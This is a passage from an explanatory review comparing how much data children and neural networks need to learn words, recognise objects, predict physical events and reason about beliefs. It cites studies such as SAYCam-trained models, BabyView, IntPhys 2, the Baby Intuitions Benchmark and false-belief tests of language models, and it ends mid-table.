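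Word frequency alone explained over 90 percent of the variation in when four trained networks learned each word, compared with about 1 percent in children. The networks' first words included "a", "of" and "the", while children's included "ball", "mommy" and "woof". Children learned words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness made no significant difference to when the networks learned a word.

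The children and the networks had different input, since the networks trained on books and Wikipedia, where sentences are more than three times as long as in speech to children. The 1 percent figure also hides much of the effect of frequency, because children are late to say some very common words, such as "the" and "if". After accounting for word type and other properties, Chang and Bergen found that children learned frequent words earlier. Even then, five properties together explained 43 percent of the variation in children and at least 92 percent in the networks.

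The measure has since become standard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes an optional task that converts a model's surprisals into predicted ages and scores the error in months. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) applies the measure to models shown a scene before and after an action, and records when their surprisal at the words for the action and its objects crosses a threshold.

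### Whether the exponents measure the same thing

Parents' reports may exaggerate the speed-up. Frank acknowledges that the checklists reflect changes in children's general ability to speak as well as the number of words they know. A child who begins to talk clearly may suddenly seem to know dozens of words they have understood for months. Frank used data on the words children say partly because parents report these more reliably than the words children understand. In eye-tracking experiments, which record where infants look when they hear a word, comprehension improves sharply soon after the first birthday. Parents' reports of comprehension rise steadily instead, so the checklists can also miss real changes.

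The size of κ also depends on when we start counting experience. Frank's formula starts at birth. If we assumed that useful experience began at nine months, the total would grow from 9 months' worth to 15 between 18 and 24 months, an increase of two thirds instead of one third. The same 24-fold rise in the odds would then need an exponent of about 6, which is still far above 1.

A more serious difficulty is that a sharp threshold can produce a steep curve even if the drops don't grow. In the original bucket story, the child says nothing until the bucket is full and then says the word. The probability jumps from zero to one, so the curve is infinitely steep although every drop is the same size. If we blur the threshold slightly, we get the kind of curve that Frank's formula describes with a κ of 11. For any single word, then, we can't use the formula to tell whether the drops grew or the threshold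 was sharp.

Counts of how often children hear each word before saying it partly settle whether each exposure teaches them more as they get older. If each exposure always taught the same amount, we would expect late words to need at least as many exposures as early ones. Frank estimates that children hear "book" thousands of times before first saying it, but need fewer exposures for words they learn later. The trend is fairly clear for nouns, where age of acquisition accounts for 38 percent of the variation in these counts, but weaker for verbs, adjectives and function words, where it accounts for 13 percent or less. A delay in starting to talk would also inflate the counts for early words, because a child keeps hearing "ball" between understanding it and first saying it.

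The comparison with GPT-2 has the same problem. Frank used the same type of curve for both learners, but it tracks the proportion of children who say a word and the gradual fall in the network's surprisal. Training many networks and counting how many had passed a cutoff on each word would be a closer match. Networks trained in the same way are very similar, so that count might jump from none to all over a narrow range of data, which could make the networks' exponent look much higher.

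Other researchers doubt that surprisal measures word learning at all. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) points out that surprisal describes how predictable a word is on one occasion, whereas age of acquisition describes the outcome of many encounters. A child may know the word "giraffe" and still not expect to hear it next. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) adds that surprisal is almost the same quantity that training reduces. It proposes testing whether a model can tell real words from invented ones, and cites a result in which ordinary GPT-2 models did so about 70 percent of the time, while a version that reads single characters succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time.

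Frank describes the evidence as statistical fit and model comparison, not a causal manipulation. The difference between exponents of about 11 and about 1 is large enough to persist when the word list, language or data filtering changes. But more data of the same kind wouldn't solve the threshold problem, which concerns what the exponent means.

### Separating age from experience

Children typically hear more speech as they get older, so Frank's data can't show whether age or the added speech makes learning faster. Frank offers two possible causes. One is that older children have better memories and recognise words faster. The other is learning to learn, in which children use the language they already know to work out new words. Knowing more words may not be enough on its own. Frank cites a simulation study in which letting early words help with later ones changed the timing of vocabulary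 growth but could not create acceleration.

International adoption partly separates age from experience, because a child adopted at four may start learning English without knowing any. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2012), in *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise*, followed 9 children adopted as preschoolers and 14 adopted as infants. Once they knew about 20 English words, the preschoolers at first learned 85 words a month, compared with 23 for the infants. The infants then sped up, while the preschoolers slowed down, possibly because the preschoolers were running out of words on the vocabulary checklist.

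Among the infants, age explained 44 percent of the variation in vocabulary, and time spent in the United States added at most 2 points. Among the preschoolers, time in the country explained 60 percent and age added at most 3 points. An infant's months of hearing English therefore added little to what age already predicted, which is hard to explain if children learn the same amount from each bit of English they hear, whatever their age.

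The preschoolers learned quickly before they knew much English, so knowledge of English can't be the main reason older children learn faster. But they had already learned a first language, and they may have carried over a general understanding of how words work. The study can't separate the effect of that understanding from the effect of maturation, and its sample of 23 children is small.

Age seems to matter much less for the order in which children learn words. *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition* (Coffey and Snedeker, 2024) compared 53 adopted preschoolers with 53 younger children who knew the same number of English words. Both groups mostly knew words that were common and easy to picture, although ease of picturing had slightly less effect on which words the preschoolers knew. Coffey and Snedeker conclude that which words children learn next depends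 mainly on how much of the language they already know, and attribute the increase in speed to maturation.

### Learning words from one child's video

Frank's networks had only transcripts, while children can usually see what people are talking about. To test whether seeing helps, researchers use SAYCam, a set of video recordings from head cameras worn by three children. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), the families recorded about once a week while the children were roughly 6 to 32 months old, and any non-profit institution can get access. Published totals range from 415 hours, in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), to more than 500.

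Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, Sam, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. The recordings yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, containing about 225,000 words. They covered around 1 percent of Sam's waking hours over that period.

The network has two parts. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other does the same for an utterance by averaging vectors for its words. The image part had already trained on Sam's video without any labels. Training then takes a small batch of N frames with their utterances and makes each frame's vector v more similar to the vector u of its own utterance than to those of the others. This is a contrastive objective, and for the frames the loss is:

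$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_i \cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network matches frame i to the right utterance. The product v · u is larger when two vectors are more alike, and τ (tau) is a constant that sets how much small differences count. With eight pairs in a batch, a network that guessed would have a loss of log 8, or about 2.1. A second loss measures how well the network matches utterances to frames, and training reduces the average of the two. Nothing in the data labels which word goes with which object. The network can learn this only from how often they occur together, since "ball" occurs with balls more often than with other things.

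The main test resembles one that psychologists give to infants. The network receives a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, and has to choose the frame that shows what the word names. Across 22 words, it chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When it was trained with the utterances shuffled so that they no longer matched what Sam was seeing, it scored 26.7 percent.

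CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test. It had over 10,000 times as many pairs as Sam's network had utterances, so the extra data seem to have made almost no difference on this test. But on clean pictures of single objects on a white background, covering 64 words, Sam's network scored 34.7 percent and CLIP scored 99.4 percent. Sam's network had learned to recognise the objects mainly in the places where Sam saw them.

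The data are also a poor source of labels. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) note in *Objects Before Words* that the speech in such recordings is sparse and often out of sync with the video, so the thing named may not be in view. Their network, which has a built-in tendency to pick out objects first, scored 2.6 points higher than the original on a 15-word version of the test.

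### Three children and more data

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, extended the work to all three children. They transcribed the full recordings with speech-recognition software, which produced 266,000 utterances, and trained separate networks on each child's data. On a new test of 41 words, the best scores for the three children's data were 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest score came from a child whose recordings often captured the parents discussing something unrelated to what the camera showed. The method therefore works for more than one unusual child, but its results depend on how often people talk about what the child can see.

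More data from Sam helped modestly. The network scored 56.9 percent on the 22-word test with automatic transcripts of the original videos, and 63.2 percent with about three times as many utterances, which is roughly a seventh fewer errors. A learner that was speeding up would presumably gain more, but CLIP's score suggests that the test leaves little room for improvement. Some of the test's categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in the frames even for a much better-trained model.

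The number of words is also small compared with the roughly 300 that children understand by the age of 18 to 24 months, though that comparison is a little unfair to the network, which had 1 percent of Sam's experience. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, the computational linguist Eva Portelance points out that the study tested only nouns for physical objects, whereas children also learn verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas. Vong and colleagues expect verbs to be hard for a network that sees separate still frames.

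The network also had help that the figure of 61 hours leaves out. Sam turned towards interesting things and interacted with the people who named them, so the camera recorded what a child had already selected. The network received written transcripts with the word boundaries already marked. It could also go through the same recordings up to 400 times, which would turn a corpus of 225,000 words into as many as 90 million words of exposure.

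*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) also points out that such networks train on shuffled data, while a child experiences events once and in order. It cites Bowers, who argued in 2025 that differences like this undermine any conclusion about how children learn. Vong and colleagues claim only that simple associations are enough to begin linking words to things. Sam's recordings support that claim for a few dozen nouns, even if Sam learned them another way.

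## Learning to recognise objects and predict their motion

Before the network learned to link Sam's words to pictures, the part that processes images had already learned from Sam's unlabelled video. Researchers have also studied this kind of visual learning on its own, and the size of the data gap depends heavily on which ability they test. One ability is naming the category of an object in a clear photograph. Another is recognising the same object in a noisy, distorted or incomplete picture, which preschoolers do remarkably well. Before their first birthday, infants also expect hidden objects to continue existing and moving objects to follow continuous paths.

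### Object categories from headcam video

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on the SAYCam recordings, which include 194 hours of video from one child, Sam, and 141 and 137 hours from the other two. Their best method, DINO, is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no labels. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a different version of the same frame, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and turns it into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the student so that its numbers match the teacher's, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The lists can match only if they describe what the two versions have in common, mostly the objects in the picture.

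A network trained in this way can't name anything, so to test it, Orhan and Lake froze its weights and used labelled pictures to connect its numbers to category names, training at most one extra layer. On each of nine tests, they compared its score with that of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network trained on Sam's video averaged 70 percent of the ImageNet network's score, and those trained on the other two children's videos averaged 66.5 and 64.5 percent. An untrained network averaged 19 percent.

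A tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs, also gave an average of 70 percent. Sam's video had about 3.5 million frames, so reaching this average on these tests took about 27 times as many frames as photographs, partly because the frames were a fifth of a second apart and therefore often nearly identical.

The network trained on Sam's video grouped dogs, birds, vehicles and food without any labels, although it relied more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports category distinctions in the brain activity of two-month-olds, who have been awake for well under a thousand hours. So there is no obvious gap between babies and networks in the amount of data they need for rough grouping. Naming is harder to compare, because the extra layer in the ImageNet test learned from the full set of about a million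 labelled photographs, far more than any parent labels for a child.

Long, Sparks and colleagues expected better recordings to help, so for *The BabyView dataset* (2024) they collected 868 hours of video from 31 families, using a high-resolution camera with a view wide enough to include adults' faces as well as the child's hands. They then trained DINOv2, a newer version of the same method. It named 52.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly after training on SAYCam, and 53.3 percent when they added half of the BabyView video. Adding the other half did not change the score. Training on ImageNet's own photographs gave 77.6 percent. Training on 3,670 hours of headcam video from adults gave only 54.4 percent, so the problem seems to be everyday video in general rather than the child's point of view.

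The speech in these recordings was much better training data than the pictures. GPT-2 learned about as much grammar from BabyView transcripts as from the same number of words from CHILDES. Long and colleagues suspect that speech worked better partly because a transcript is already divided into words, while a video frame isn't divided into objects.

Training on each frame separately may also waste information in the video. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, found that networks trained on video clips learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than networks trained on still frames from the same recordings.

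### How much video would match human accuracy

Estimates of how much everyday video a network would need to match people on ImageNet range from a few years to more than a billion years. The human standard comes from two trained adults, who studied 13 labelled examples of each category and had five guesses per picture. One was wrong 5 percent of the time and the other 12 percent, so researchers usually treat 90 percent as human-level accuracy.

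Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks on up to 1,301 hours of headcam video and films, then extended the trend to estimate how much video they would need to reach 90 percent accuracy. The networks were trained with either DINO or temporal classification. Temporal classification trains a network to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame comes from. The table gives the estimates in years of video running 24 hours a day.

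| Labelled photographs used after the video | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of ImageNet, as in the human test | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2 percent of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, training one added layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

These numbers are so large because accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of video. In the one-percent condition, both methods scored about 43 percent after 1,301 hours. The trend lines imply that ten times as much video adds about seven points for temporal classification and fewer than five for DINO. To reach 90 percent, temporal classification would need almost seven tenfold increases, and DINO would need ten. A small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for DINO runs from 30 million to 300 billion years. The number of labels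 matters nearly as much, since doubling it cut the estimates by a factor of 140 for one method and 600 for the other.

Two years later, the same researcher reached a very different conclusion. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 models on up to 4,971 hours of video, mostly from adults' headcams, and varied the size of the models and the resolution of the images as well. The results fitted this formula, where n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels in each image, and each a and b is a constant estimated from the results:

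$$\text{accuracy} = (a_1 + b_1 \ln n) \times (a_2 + b_2 \ln d) \times (a_3 + b_3 \ln r)$$

The three factors multiply, so a larger model improves more with each additional hour of video. In the Chinchilla formula for language models, the size and data terms add instead. Much of Orhan's optimism depends on this difference.

The largest model in the experiment scored 71.4 percent with 2 percent of ImageNet's labels. Quadrupling the video, the parameters and the pixels is projected to raise this to 93.6 percent. The video would then total 20,000 hours, about as much as a child awake for 12 hours a day sees in four and a half years. With only the 1 percent of labels that the human annotators had, the projected score is 83.5 percent.

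Matching people on distorted versions of ImageNet would take much more. Even with 25 times as much of everything and the extra labels, the projected accuracy is 70.6 percent, slightly below the human average of 72.3 percent. Watching that much video would take 28 years at 12 hours a day. The formula would also eventually predict accuracy above 100 percent, which is a reason to be wary of extending it far.

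Long and colleagues increased only the amount of data and estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours, or about 2,300 years at 12 hours a day. Orhan's 2023 results give between one million and 100 million years if the model stays small and the resolution low. The amount of data a network needs therefore depends heavily on its size. These estimates don't describe a child's performance, because toddlers don't know all of ImageNet's categories, which include more than a hundred dog breeds.

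### Learning a new category from a few examples

*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compares children and networks more directly, using the same unfamiliar objects for both. Qiu and Leong taught invented categories such as "modis" to 24 children aged five to seven and to an 18-layer image network. Shape, size or surface pattern determined which objects belonged to a category. The learners saw six pairs of pictures for each category, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then had to pick out members of the category from new pictures.

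When shape defined the category and the paired objects were easy to compare, children made no mistakes after a single labelled pair. The network scored 53 percent, about the same as guessing, and reached 80 percent with all six labels. But when size defined the category and the objects also differed in other ways, the network made no mistakes, while the children scored between 48 and 62 percent.

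Five-year-olds have had years to learn that shape is a good guide to what something is. This makes them look very efficient when shape is the right feature, but hinders them when size is. The network also received a signal showing whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" It could go through the examples 200 times, whereas the children saw each pair for six seconds. The study therefore shows which features each learner picks up easily, but doesn't give a single ratio between the amounts of data they need.

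### Distorted and incomplete pictures

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and teenagers aged 4 to 15, along with nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a chair or a clock. In one experiment, 48 of the children saw pictures in which up to 35 percent of the pixels had turned black or white. Another 46 saw pictures distorted in a different way, and 52 saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

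The youngest children, aged four to six, made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, mostly because they did poorly on certain categories. They recognised 36 percent of clear pictures of clocks, while adults recognised 97 percent. But distortion reduced the children's and adults' accuracy by about the same proportion. The children also did better on distorted pictures than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on 14 million, 940 million and 3.6 billion images were much more robust to distortion, and some of them outperformed adults.

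Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images each learner had seen. Their highest estimate for people counts every fixation, a brief pause of the eyes on one spot, as a new image, which gives about 779 million images for 13- to 15-year-olds. SWAG, the only network about as robust as these teenagers, was trained on its 3.6 billion images twice, for a total of 7.2 billion, about nine times as many.

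Counting every fixation as a separate image gives a high estimate, since someone looking around a kitchen sees much the same thing from one second to the next. At about three fixations a second, 779 million fixations take roughly 260 million seconds. If we counted only one image a minute, the same teenager would have seen just over four million, and SWAG's 3.6 billion distinct images would be more than 800 times as many. But BiT-M, trained on 14 million distinct images, was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who has seen about 13 million if we count one every eight seconds. For this ability, a network's training set can therefore be about the same size as a person's or several hundred times larger, depending on the network and how we count.

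The children's robustness barely improved after age nine, which also suggests that experience after early childhood adds little to it. The study can't show how much the first four years contribute.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, gave 128 children aged three to five a harder task. Each child saw an outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a distracting pattern immediately before and after it, and then chose which of two objects the outline showed. Some children saw complete outlines, and others saw outlines with disrupted or missing parts. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, even at 100 milliseconds. Three-year-olds beat chance at every duration when the outlines were complete, but usually not when parts were disrupted or missing.

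The researchers gave the same task to large image networks and to smaller ones designed to resemble the brain's visual system. They tried several ways of reading out each network's answer and kept the best score. Even so, the networks rarely matched four- and five-year-olds, and matched younger children mainly on the fastest or hardest trials. One of the smaller networks, trained on 1.5 million images, did at least as well as a much larger network trained on 14 million.

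A later version of the study appeared in Science Advances in 2025. According to Temple University (2025), the only models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than a person could ever have. This fits the results for SWAG, where a network matched human performance after training on an enormous number of images.

People and the networks seem to rely on different information to recognise objects. Huber and colleagues found that when shape and texture conflict, children and adults mostly go by shape, while the networks rely more on texture. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test in which toddlers recognised familiar objects from silhouettes, which have no texture, about as well as from realistic pictures.

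One possible source of this preference is the poor eyesight of newborns, who see a blurry world with little colour. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes networks trained on video that started grey or blurred and gradually gained colour or sharpness, or that kept the original order of the frames. All these networks recognised objects more robustly. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*. These results are more encouraging than those from BabyLM, where ordering text from easy to hard has brought no consistent gains. Blur may work differently from simple sentences because it removes fine texture and leaves the network little to learn from except overall shape.

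### Chicks raised in controlled surroundings

Researchers can control almost everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with objects that had ordinary surfaces learned to recognise them from different viewpoints. Chicks raised with line drawings of objects performed at chance, even after more than 100 hours with the drawings. The walls, floor and food in their chambers had surface features, so the chicks apparently needed to see such features on the objects themselves.

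Preschoolers can recognise outlines, but they have spent years looking at solid, textured things. The chick results suggest that outlines may be easy to recognise only after that kind of experience.

The chick experiments also complicate the claim that networks need a lot of data. Chicks that spent a hundred hours with line drawings performed no better than chance, so hours of experience are a poor measure of data unless two learners have seen the same things. Researchers can match what a chick and a network see by reproducing the views inside the chamber and training the network on them. Headcam recordings match a child's experience much less closely.

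### Expecting objects to persist and move lawfully

Psychologists test infants' knowledge of physics by showing them events that should be impossible. For example, a toy rolls behind a screen, which then drops to reveal nothing there. If infants look longer at this than at a similar event in which the toy is still there, psychologists infer that it violated their expectations. Researchers have adapted the method for networks that predict video. They measure surprise as the difference between what the network predicted and what appeared, then check whether average surprise is higher for the impossible version of an event than for the possible one.

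V-JEPA, a network from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. It predicts an abstract description of each part instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to guess details such as every leaf on a tree. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA could tell possible events from impossible ones in both real and synthetic videos without being trained on the test, though it did better in some conditions than in others. They concluded that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

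Models did much worse on IntPhys 2, a harder test that adds moving cameras, changing light and shadows, and objects that naturally block one another from view. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam's 472 hours, and it scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. A version that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54 percent. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.73 million hours, scored 52 percent. People scored 96 percent.

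The gap in performance is very large, but we can't convert it into a ratio of data. The network with the most video had over 13,000 times as much as the network with the least and scored slightly lower, so we can't tell from these results how much video would be enough. The scores may also understate what the networks learned. In the events that Su and colleagues examined closely, each network's surprise was very similar for the possible and impossible versions, so small amounts of noise could determine which version scored higher. SAYCam also covers only a small part of what a child sees, and it doesn't capture what children learn by moving and handling things.

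A different training method does much better with a child's video, at least on simpler tests. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on BabyView's 868 hours, or about three months of waking life. The network receives one complete frame and 10 percent of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest of the later frame. The fragments of the later frame are too sparse to show what things look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the earlier frame and use the fragments to work out how they moved.

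The researchers can then extract information about a scene by changing the network's input. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it. The network usually predicts that the whole cup will move and the table will stay still, so the pixels that move in the prediction belong to the cup. Similar procedures show how points move and how far away objects are.

The network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 percent accuracy and picked out objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of labelled images. It did almost as well after training on 132 hours of video from one child. Results were also similar when it trained on that child's recordings only once, in chronological order, with shuffling only within periods of up to a day. This partly answers the objection that networks, unlike children, learn from shuffled data and repeated passes.

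Aw and colleagues also made a physics test in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. Their network and the standard V-JEPA 2 both scored close to 100 percent on most parts of it, but a V-JEPA 2 trained only on BabyView did not. This test measures sample efficiency more fairly than IntPhys 2 because two networks reached about the same level with very different amounts of video. The standard V-JEPA 2 used roughly two thousand times as much if it trained on the 1.73 million hours that Su and colleagues report, though it may not have needed all of them. The result suggests that much of the gap on this kind of task comes from how networks learn.

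The network's designers built in procedures for finding an object's edges and judging distance, and they suggest that evolution may have given children something similar. The physics test also shows the network where the hand ends up, covers only a very short time, and has no scores from children. It doesn't test object permanence, because the network sees only two frames and has no memory of what went behind the screen.

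## Learning to reason about other people

The network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's video could predict what happens when a hand pushes an object. To predict whether a person will reach for the object, a learner has to work out what that person wants and knows. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and infants show parts of it before they can talk.

There is less evidence on social reasoning than on language or objects. Researchers can count the words a child hears or the hours a camera records, but they have not agreed on how to count social data. They could count hours spent watching people or sentences about what somebody thinks, and each measure would give a different gap between children and neural networks.

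### Four things to learn about people

A learner should expect people to pursue their goals efficiently. Suppose a small shape keeps going around a barrier to reach an object, and then the barrier disappears. An observer who expects efficiency will be surprised if the shape still takes the detour.

The learner should also infer preferences. If a shape goes eight times to a blue object on the left and ignores a red one on the right, and the objects then swap places, the learner should expect the shape to go to the blue object on the right.

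Tracking false beliefs is harder. David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. When David comes back for the wine, he will probably look in the garage.

Finally, a listener has to understand what speakers imply. If someone asks a colleague about a promotion and the colleague starts praising the food, the colleague probably doesn't want to discuss the promotion. Tests for small models measure a simpler skill, telling a normal reply from an odd one. For example, "With milk" is a normal reply to "How do you like your tea?", while "In a cup" is odd.

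### Goals and preferences in infants and networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns infant experiments on goals and preferences into a test that both babies and networks can take. The videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. The observer watches eight clips in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently, and then a ninth with either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in the tests of intuitive physics, an infant should look longer at the unexpected ending, and a network should make a larger prediction error on it. The network's error is measured at the moment in the ninth clip that it predicts worst. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

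The researchers used four-fifths of a set of 28,000 practice episodes to train three networks and held back the rest for checking. Two networks predicted the agent's next move and one predicted the next video frame. The test required the networks to combine things that the practice episodes showed separately. In some episodes, an agent kept choosing the same one of two objects right beside it, and in others it travelled to a single object.

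In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The first experiment used two tasks, with 24 infants on each, and the second used six, with 47 to 49 infants on each. The table gives the networks' scores on the full benchmark beside the infants' reactions in the second experiment.

| What the observer should expect | Networks (percent correct) | 11-month-olds |
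|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its preferred object to a new place | 26–48 | Looked longer at the unexpected ending |
| A new agent need not share the preference | 48–50 | No reliable difference |
| The agent settles for the other object only if its favourite is blocked | 74–82 | No reliable difference |
| The agent takes a short path after a barrier moves | 93–99 | Looked longer at the unexpected ending |
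| The agent fetches a key only when it needs one | 67–80 | No reliable difference |

The networks predicted efficient paths well but preferences badly. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26 percent, worse than guessing, because it had learned where the agent usually went and ignored which object was there. The networks also generalized efficiency too broadly. Two of them hardly distinguished a detour by an agent that had always moved efficiently from one by an agent that had wandered from the start.

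The infants' results are modest too. They passed the preference and efficiency tasks in both experiments, but the preference result in the second was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). On the sixth task, which showed agents that had moved inefficiently from the start, they again showed no reliable difference. Earlier studies with livelier displays had found some of the abilities that these infants didn't show, at about the same age. For example, infants of 9 and 13 months expected a person to keep reaching for the same toy, but did not expect a different person to reach for it. The bare shapes may have been hard for babies to interpret.

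Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern. The networks' distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while an imaginary observer that was never surprised had a distance of 0.14. An observer with no reactions does well on this measure because the infants' own reactions were weak on most tasks. The clearest difference between the infants and the networks is on the preference task, which the infants passed and every network failed.

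An infant saw eight clips before each test, while the networks had about 200,000 to learn from. But an 11-month-old has been awake for up to 4,000 hours, many of them spent around people, whereas the networks had seen only shapes on a grid. Gandhi and colleagues allow for this by letting entrants train their models on other material first, so the benchmark doesn't give a ratio between the data networks need and the data infants need.

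### What a built-in prior can do

A program that starts with suitable assumptions can pass the benchmark with very little data. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote one that assumes agents have lasting preferences and take more or less efficient routes to what they want. It gives the probability that an agent in situation s takes action a as:

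$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Q is the negative of the total penalty for reaching the goal through that action, and β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose one step leads to the goal with a total penalty of 4 and another with a total penalty of 6. An agent with β = 1 is e², or about 7, times as likely to take the first step, and an agent with β = 0 moves at random.

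As the program watches the eight clips, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the agent's efficiency and preferences. If it began by treating every possible strength of preference between two objects as equally likely, eight choices of the blue object would raise the probability of a ninth to 90 percent.

The program scored between 96 and 99.7 percent on the benchmark's five main tasks. Its designers had supplied the rules of the grid and the position of every object, whereas the networks had to work these out from video. The designers also used synthetic episodes to tune the step that turns surprise into a rating. The result shows that a good prior can replace a lot of data in a small world whose rules the designers already know. Its accuracy isn't evidence that the program reasons like an infant, because it scored 98.5 percent or more on three tasks where the infants showed no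 reliable reaction.

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer on the same benchmark without building in such a theory. It matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks had, although an analysis of its individual errors was less favourable.

### When children understand false beliefs

In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out, then asked where he would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where the boy had left the chocolate, while 57 percent of those aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine did. Children who guessed would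 sometimes have been right, so the youngest were presumably pointing to where the chocolate really was.

Most children start to pass false-belief tasks at around the age of five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. Infants may already have a simpler version of the ability to reason about beliefs. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a study in which 15-month-olds looked for less time when an actor searched where she had left a toy than when she searched where it had been moved in her absence. Some researchers conclude that the infants understood her belief, while others think a weaker form of representation would explain the result. At the same rate of exposure, a 15-month-old has heard only about 12.5 million words, so the estimate of how much language a child needs depends heavily on which interpretation is right.

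### The dispute over language models

The training data of language models probably includes the classic false-belief stories, along with the correct answers and decades of discussion. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answers. This also undermines any comparison of how much data children and models need, since a model could memorise an answer from a single page of its training text.

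Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this problem in a study published in 2024. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But a model can learn the usual plot without having seen a particular story. Tomer Ullman had shown this in 2023 by making small changes to standard tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person would believe the label.

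Researchers have since reported better results for larger commercial models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a study by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which such models performed about as well as adults. Street and colleagues (2026) reported adult-level performance on higher-order tasks, which involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Companies rarely disclose what these models were trained on, so outsiders can't rule out that the models memorised test items, or relate the scores to the amount of training data.

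Models whose weights anyone can download are more useful for this question, because their developers usually disclose how large the models are and how much text they were trained on, and a few publish the text itself. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 such models, all much weaker than the best systems of 2026, on 192 short stories like the one about David's wine. In half of the stories the character doesn't see the object being moved, and in the other half the character sees the move and should look in the new place. Each story stops just before the final location, and the model's answer counts as correct if it gives the right place a higher probability than the other one. The best models scored 74.5 percent and the average was 56.4 percent, while 613 people scored 82.7 percent.

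The scores depend heavily on how the last sentence begins. The table shows the accuracy Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured at the end of pretraining for four sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data.

| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Watched the move, "goes to get" | Watched the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
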